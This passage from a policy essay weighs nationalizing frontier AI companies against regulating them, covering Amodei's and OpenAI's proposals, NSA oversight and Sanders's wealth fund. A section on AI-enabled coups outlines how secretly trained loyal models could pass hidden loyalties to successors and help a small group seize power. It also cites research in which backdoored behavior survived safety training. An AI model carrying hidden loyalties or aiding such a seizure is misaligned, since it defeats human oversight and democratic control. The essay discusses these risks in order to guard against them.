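Thierer also takes the internet as proof that technology flourishes when entrepreneurs need no permission. That fairly describes the internet of the 1990s, but the Defense Department had paid for much of the research that made it possible. Erwin uses the same history to argue that government control held the internet back by as much as 17 years. ARPANET, the Pentagon's early network, admitted only certain research organizations, and Erwin dates the internet's birth to 1983, when a common protocol linked ARPANET to networks that outsiders had built. But the Defense Department had also funded that protocol's development. The history supports state funding for early research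 and open access afterward.

Erwin's other example is Samuel Langley's federally funded flying machine, which fell into the Potomac in 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. Defenders of state projects can cite equally famous successes. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, and NASA put people on the moon by President Kennedy's deadline. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* notes that private companies did essential work on both projects, but that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated it. Fortune's AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, says the government also paid for early AI research and largely directed it.

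Both sides choose their historical examples knowing how the projects turned out. The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that a government can organize a huge technical effort when it is the only customer and success is easy to recognize. Frontier AI meets neither condition, because it has millions of customers and its developers disagree about what AGI would be. The crash of Samuel Langley's government-funded airplane in 1903 shows that a government-backed project can fail, but private projects fail too.

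Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines, may be a better guide. Companies designed the vaccines, while the government paid for doses in advance and helped with testing and manufacturing. Regulators authorized the first vaccine within seven months of the program's launch. Its success is an argument for governments to contract with AI companies rather than own them.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, has not tested whether the government would develop AI more safely or competently than companies. It is a platform that gives scientists access to the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, supercomputers and data, although its founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project. An article from the Alexander Hamilton Society points out that the mission has no way to draw on the companies' ability to build larger models.

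Researchers might also leave if the state took control. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and security clearances normally require American citizenship, which many AI researchers do not have. Some would work for less if they thought a state project would be safer, but researchers could also move to a foreign company. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers avoid much of this problem by keeping private companies and investors in their plans. The risk of losing researchers is therefore a strong objection to a laboratory staffed by civil servants, but a much weaker one to a project that works through contractors.

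People who want AI to slow down may not mind a clumsy state project. Cowen treats delay as a loss because he expects competitors to keep going. Someone who thinks China is far behind, or that it would slow down too, could count the delay as a benefit. But a project that is slow because it has lost its best people may also be careless.

### Two proposals from the companies

The companies have proposed arrangements that would leave them in private hands. On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they are:

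- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
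- A waiting period applies before a much more capable model can help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen give the length as 60 to 90 days.
- The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

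OpenAI had proposed a milder system on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for making CAISI a permanent body and requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block anything.

| | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government agencies or licensed organizations | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies |
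| Can the government block a release? | Yes, through a defined procedure | No |
| Can it block training? | Yes | No |
| Limit on AI that improves AI | A waiting period | None, though CAISI would measure progress toward it |
| State laws | States could go further in most areas | Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks |

OpenAI's proposal would also let a company release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline. An understaffed CAISI might then let dangerous models through because it ran late. But if there were no deadline, officials could delay a model indefinitely without giving a reason. OpenAI had good cause to worry about that a few weeks later, when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

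The more important difference is over models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would require an evaluation before a public release, although periodic outside assessments would also cover powerful internal models. Amodei would let the government stop a dangerous model during training. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman moved closer to his position by calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

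### Why companies might ask for limits on themselves

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A large company can spread the cost of audits and risk assessments over billions of dollars in sales, while a startup might not be able to afford them. Sacks thinks the rules would be especially hard on businesses that make many small custom models.

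In October, Sacks had complained more specifically that a bill Anthropic drafted would reach beyond Big Tech. The bill counts any model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $3 million in eight years, and many more companies would exceed the threshold. Sacks is right about this flaw, but lawmakers could fix it by raising the threshold over time.

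Regulatory capture explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory testing favors companies that can afford it. A waiting period would mostly hurt Anthropic and its closest rivals, since a startup without a frontier model would have no release to delay. It could still help the leaders if it kept a fast-growing competitor from overtaking them.

A simpler explanation is that each company would accept a slower pace if the others had to accept it too. In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei wrote that a single company that was not careful could endanger the public, even if most of the others were. Anthropic has taken some steps alone, including delaying the training of its next model by six weeks and waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on making later ones more capable. A company that went much further by itself would lose customers and researchers to its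 rivals, which would build the dangerous model anyway.

Companies may also support a law because they consider the alternatives worse. According to Slashdot, Altman said early in 2026 that he had sensed the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions" people asked him. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, so a company that offers a draft now can influence the result. After the events of June, Anthropic may prefer a law with deadlines and appeals to another letter from the Commerce Department.

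In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, thinks the companies' motives should not settle the matter. He accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators inside AI companies to bank inspectors, who have an effect because the government can punish the bank. This is a good objection to voluntary monitoring, but it also supports the part of Amodei's plan that would let the government block a model.

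### A civilian regulator or an intelligence agency

An administration that wanted a capable reviewer within months might choose the NSA, which knows more than any civilian body about hacking and foreign spies and already has cleared staff and secure computers. OpenAI concedes in its blueprint that CAISI would need more money, faster hiring and access to classified computing before it could take on much more.

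But hacking is only one of the dangers on Amodei's list, and the NSA has no special expertise in biology or in keeping control of an AI system. The agency would also have a conflict of interest, since it might want to hold back a model that was helping it spy. And because it works in secret, it couldn't easily publish its findings, so outsiders couldn't check them for mistakes.

OpenAI sensibly suggests that the security agencies lend people and data to CAISI, a civilian body, which would write the evaluation. Congress could go further and let a civilian regulator block a model, with a quick appeal to a court. The regulator would have its own biases, since the Commerce Department also promotes American industry, but companies and Congress could see its reasons and dispute them.

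The best remaining argument for state ownership is that companies have little reason to pay for safety work that earns nothing, while a state laboratory could choose to fund it. Forethought describes a limited version, in which a central project only trains and tests the basic models and lets competing companies adapt and sell versions that are nearly as good. It also describes a system in which separate companies need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model, which is close to Amodei's proposal. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either system matters more than the choice between them. It tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. Cowen likewise writes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) that the biggest risk is a government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy itself".

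## Whether state control would make power over AI more accountable

Forethought opposes a single state project mainly because it fears concentrated power. Many people who want to nationalize AI companies have the same fear, but they worry about executives and investors. Power is accountable when other people can find out how someone uses it, demand reasons, and overrule or remove that person. The two sides disagree about whether a government that controlled AI would meet this standard better than the companies do.

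### The democratic case for public ownership

A few executives now make decisions that most countries leave to public officials. Dario Amodei decided which military uses of Claude were unacceptable. He and Sam Altman also decide how fast to build systems that could put many people out of work and that some of their employees consider too dangerous to release. Voters did not choose either man and cannot remove him. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot.

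Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, makes this case most angrily. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, yet keeps working on AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to impress investors. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026), calls ownership of AI "a sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing. Ackerman had explained how this would work a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. The government would wait until the companies needed a rescue, then use the Defense Production Act to impose contract terms close to confiscation.

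Ackerman unfairly claims that Anthropic thinks a model should be "permitted" to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. He bases this on a bill the company drafted, which would let regulators block a model only above that threshold, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a catastrophic risk.

A more serious problem is who would hold the power. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is "embedding itself within the Security State", but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, and in an earlier essay Ackerman imagines the military in operational control of the data centers. He has a future left-wing government in mind, but any later president could use the same powers for other purposes.

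The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose a more limited plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They doubt that the business can be profitable, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models nearly as good. If investors give up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

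Investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press. The national laboratory plan would leave more power with the president than the phrase "democratic control" suggests. Congress could question the laboratory and cut its budget, but the laboratory's head would work for the executive branch.

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, would leave the private companies in place. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build its own data centers and models and hire its own engineers. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like railroads, which the law once barred from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Similarly, a company that rents out computing power might not be allowed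 to develop models, so that it could not favor its own. A government with its own models would depend less on any one supplier. As an example of the risk of such dependence, they cite Elon Musk's withholding of Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack.

Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to get more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the press than private AI does. But they also want government staff to be the first to deal with any superintelligence, probably in "a closed, classified facility". Reporters could not enter such a facility and most members of Congress would know little about it, so the most dangerous work would get the least scrutiny. They admit that the government has abused its powers, from spying on civil rights leaders to bulk data collection, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

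Public ownership might also do little for workers. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labor and that nationalizing it would not change this. A government that owned the companies would profit whenever their software replaced employees. It could spend the profits on people who lost their jobs, but it could also pay for that through taxes.

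### Joining AI to the state's other powers

State control would give power over AI to officials who already command police, soldiers and surveillance agencies. A company can cheat or spy on its customers, but it cannot arrest them.

Mass surveillance used to take a great deal of labor. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of roughly 16 million people. An AI model could analyze the messages that NSA staff have no time to read, which helps explain why Amodei would not rely on existing law to prevent mass surveillance.

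David Sacks has warned against "Central Government AI". Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks also opposed nationalization in June, just as Trump was hinting that he liked the idea of public stakes. Sacks invests in technology companies, so he has an interest in keeping them private, but the danger he names is real. If one office ran every leading model, it could influence what people heard from all of them and use the models to watch those same people.

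The R Street Institute adds that central control would lead to politicization and cronyism. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic supports this. The Pentagon relied mainly on the government's powers as a customer, but if the government had owned Anthropic, it could have dismissed Amodei.

### How AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed account of where concentrated control might lead is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), which Forethought published. The argument runs roughly like this:

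1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. These people can refuse, and the refusal of enough of them will stop a coup.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, such as planning, hacking, surveillance, administration and, with drones and robots, fighting.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it obey.
5. A small group that controlled such AI could therefore seize power with very little help.

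History supports the first two steps. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Employees can have similar power over a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI was worth little without its employees. Their power will shrink as models take over more of the programming and research.

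Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could replace human cooperation. A leader might openly deploy systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a small group might have sole use of a model so far ahead of the others that nobody else could match its planning or hacking.

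All this applies to companies too. An executive could keep the best model for internal use, or hide a loyalty in systems that the armed forces then buy. Anthropic's 2024 experiment, in which hidden bad behavior survived safety training, suggests that a buyer might fail to remove it. The experiment did not show that a model could carry out a long conspiracy.

An AI company executive has advanced AI but no army, so a coup would require getting the company's systems into weapons and government offices. A president already commands the army and could replace reluctant officers with obedient machines, but would first need control of advanced AI. Nationalization would provide that control, and so would an alliance with a friendly executive, which would require no change of ownership.

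The third step is the least certain. Drones need people to fuel and repair them, and the models of 2026 cannot run a country. But plotters would need to replace only enough soldiers that they could succeed even if the rest refused to obey. The fourth step is also uncertain. Developers still cannot make models behave reliably, so the plotters' own models might disobey them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most advanced capabilities. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause seems to offer some of this protection, because a coup is unlawful, but someone has to judge whether each order is lawful when it is given. A model that accepts an official's word that an order is lawful would provide little protection, whereas a soldier might doubt it.

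### Whether anyone can supervise an intelligence agency

Voters and reporters cannot watch an intelligence agency the way they can watch a housing department, so since the 1970s Congress has relied on substitutes for public scrutiny. The House and Senate intelligence committees hold closed hearings and help set the agencies' budgets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews surveillance, usually after hearing only the government's side. Inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head.

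The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has made the NSA change an unlawful program. In 2011 the government told the court that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic internet messages each year along with those of foreigners. Judge John Bates ruled that October that the agency's handling of the domestic messages violated the Fourth Amendment. The NSA tightened its rules and later deleted older data. But the court had approved the program for years without knowing about the problem, and it found out only because the government reported it. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major program.

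Congress's oversight failed publicly in March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly", although the telephone records program was running at the time. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned of the program three months later from Snowden's leak. Clapper then called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had misunderstood the question.

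Inspectors general are vulnerable because the president can dismiss them. In April 2020 Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment.

Congress did not design any of these bodies to judge AI models. A company could not ask the surveillance court to review a delayed release, because the court deals only with surveillance. The committees could ask which models the NSA's director had placed above the secret hacking threshold, but they would have trouble publishing the answer. These bodies are also slow. Judge Bates's ruling came more than three years after Congress authorized the program, whereas the government took Fable 5 off the market and let it return within 18 days.

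Companies also escape some scrutiny, because no general law lets outsiders inspect a model that a company uses only internally. But customers can sue Anthropic, regulators can demand its records, and as a listed company it must publish audited accounts. The NSA's supervisors must rely much more on what the agency chooses to tell them.

### A share of the profits or a share of the decisions

In June 2026 Senator Sanders and President Trump both proposed that the public own part of the AI industry. Trump said that on economics the two had "certain things that aren't that far apart", as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. The various proposals differ mainly in whether the public would get money, power or both.

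Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, as Roll Call (2026) reported. A new sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares. Sanders says in an opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The fund's managers would use the votes to block harmful decisions, according to his Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. With half the votes, they could veto a decision, but they would need at least one more vote to make a company act.

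The fund might not get half. The bill sets the tax at 50% of a company's outstanding equity and requires the company to pay it in newly issued shares, according to the American Action Forum. If only existing shares count, a company with 100 shares would issue 50 new ones, and the fund would own 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the fund half, the company would have to issue 100.

The fund's accountability is also open to question. The president would nominate its seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, according to Newsday. A president whose party held the Senate could eventually fill the commission with allies. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

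The bill's aim of paying Americans also conflicts with its aim of giving the public votes in AI companies. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Most of the specialist AI companies were losing money in mid-2026 and could not pay dividends on that scale. The fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments, and it would lose votes with each sale.

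Trump has been vaguer, and has not explained whether the government would vote its shares. He spoke of "almost a partnership with the American public" and of inviting 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). His other deals don't make the answer clear. In October he announced that taxpayers would get 40% of a new shipyard run by a subsidiary of the defense company Anduril, but Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, could find no published terms showing whether the stake gives the government any say.

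OpenAI's own proposal is a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share in the growth from AI. It reportedly offered the government 5% of the company, which was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, or a one-time gift of about $125 per American. Techdirt regards the offer as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. Fortune (2026) objects that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is a bailout. That objection is fair if the government pays cash for its shares, but Sanders would take them as a tax.

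| Proposal | Share of profits | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half, or a third on a literal reading | A veto if the fund gets half the votes |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Very little, unless the shares carry special rights |
| Trump's public stakes | Undecided | Undecided |
| A tax on AI companies | Whatever Congress sets | None |
| Schneier and Sanders's nationalization | All | All |

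A government would probably be more tempted to go easy on a company if it owned a larger share of it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that public ownership would give the government a reason to suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but has not made them greener. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, is a better example because the state owns about two-thirds of it and could direct it.

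Supporters of public stakes think they can be good for democracy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say critics overlook the "civic dividends". People might well pay more attention to AI policy if they owned some of the industry, but they might also vote for whatever raised their payments. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would pursue the two aims separately, using taxes to share the wealth and a public model to compete with private ones. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, but Schneier and Sanders admit that it does not match the best American models, so for now it would put little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic.

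### What half of Anthropic would cost

Reason (2026) argues that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause of the Constitution. If courts agreed, the government would have to pay the owners. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $875 billion at the company's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion.

The Congressional Budget Office projected in February 2026 that the federal government would spend about $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year and run a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. Buying half of this one company would cost about 12% of that year's spending. Borrowing the money would raise the year's deficit by almost half and, at a 4% rate, add $35 billion a year in interest.

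The government would own something valuable in return, but nobody could be sure how valuable. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, which implies that the offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Within a week the shares fell below the offer price, and by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. In just over two weeks, the price of half the company ranged from under $750 billion to almost $1.1 trillion.

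Buying into the whole industry would cost far more. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, which predates Anthropic's stock market listing, valued a half stake in the seven leading AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. Senator Sanders's figure is $7 trillion, almost a year of federal spending. The two estimates probably cover different sets of companies.

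Under Sanders's bill, existing shareholders would bear this cost if the courts accepted it as a tax. But a law that let a regulator block releases would give the government more power over them than a 50% stake would, and it would cost little more than the regulator's staff.

### Safeguards under either kind of ownership

Under divided authority, no single person can order a dangerous use of AI. For example, a regulator might be able to block a model but not direct the company's work. A state project could also divide authority by requiring two agencies to approve each major step. But if the heads of both agencies worked for the president, this requirement would not stop the president from abusing the technology. A private company has the same weakness if its chief executive controls the board.

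Published rules make favoritism easier to spot. The White House kept its August 2026 review framework private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reviews critics of the administration the same way as everyone else.

Courts are more useful to a private company than to a state laboratory. Anthropic won a court order protecting most of its business within 17 days of suing the government, although it lost in the other court. The head of a nationalized Anthropic would have worked for the officials who wanted the limits removed, and could have done little but resign.

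When several developers compete, it is harder for any one group to have exclusive use of the best AI. The government can also change suppliers if it stops trusting one. But competition also leads to more racing, and it protects less than it seems to if one company is far ahead, or if all the companies depend on the same officials for contracts and permission to release their models.

A system with a civilian regulator that follows published procedures, quick appeals to a court, and several private developers would combine most of these protections. It would not stop a president who had captured the regulator and ignored the courts. But that president would still need several companies and their staff to cooperate, whereas the staff of a single state project would already work for the government.
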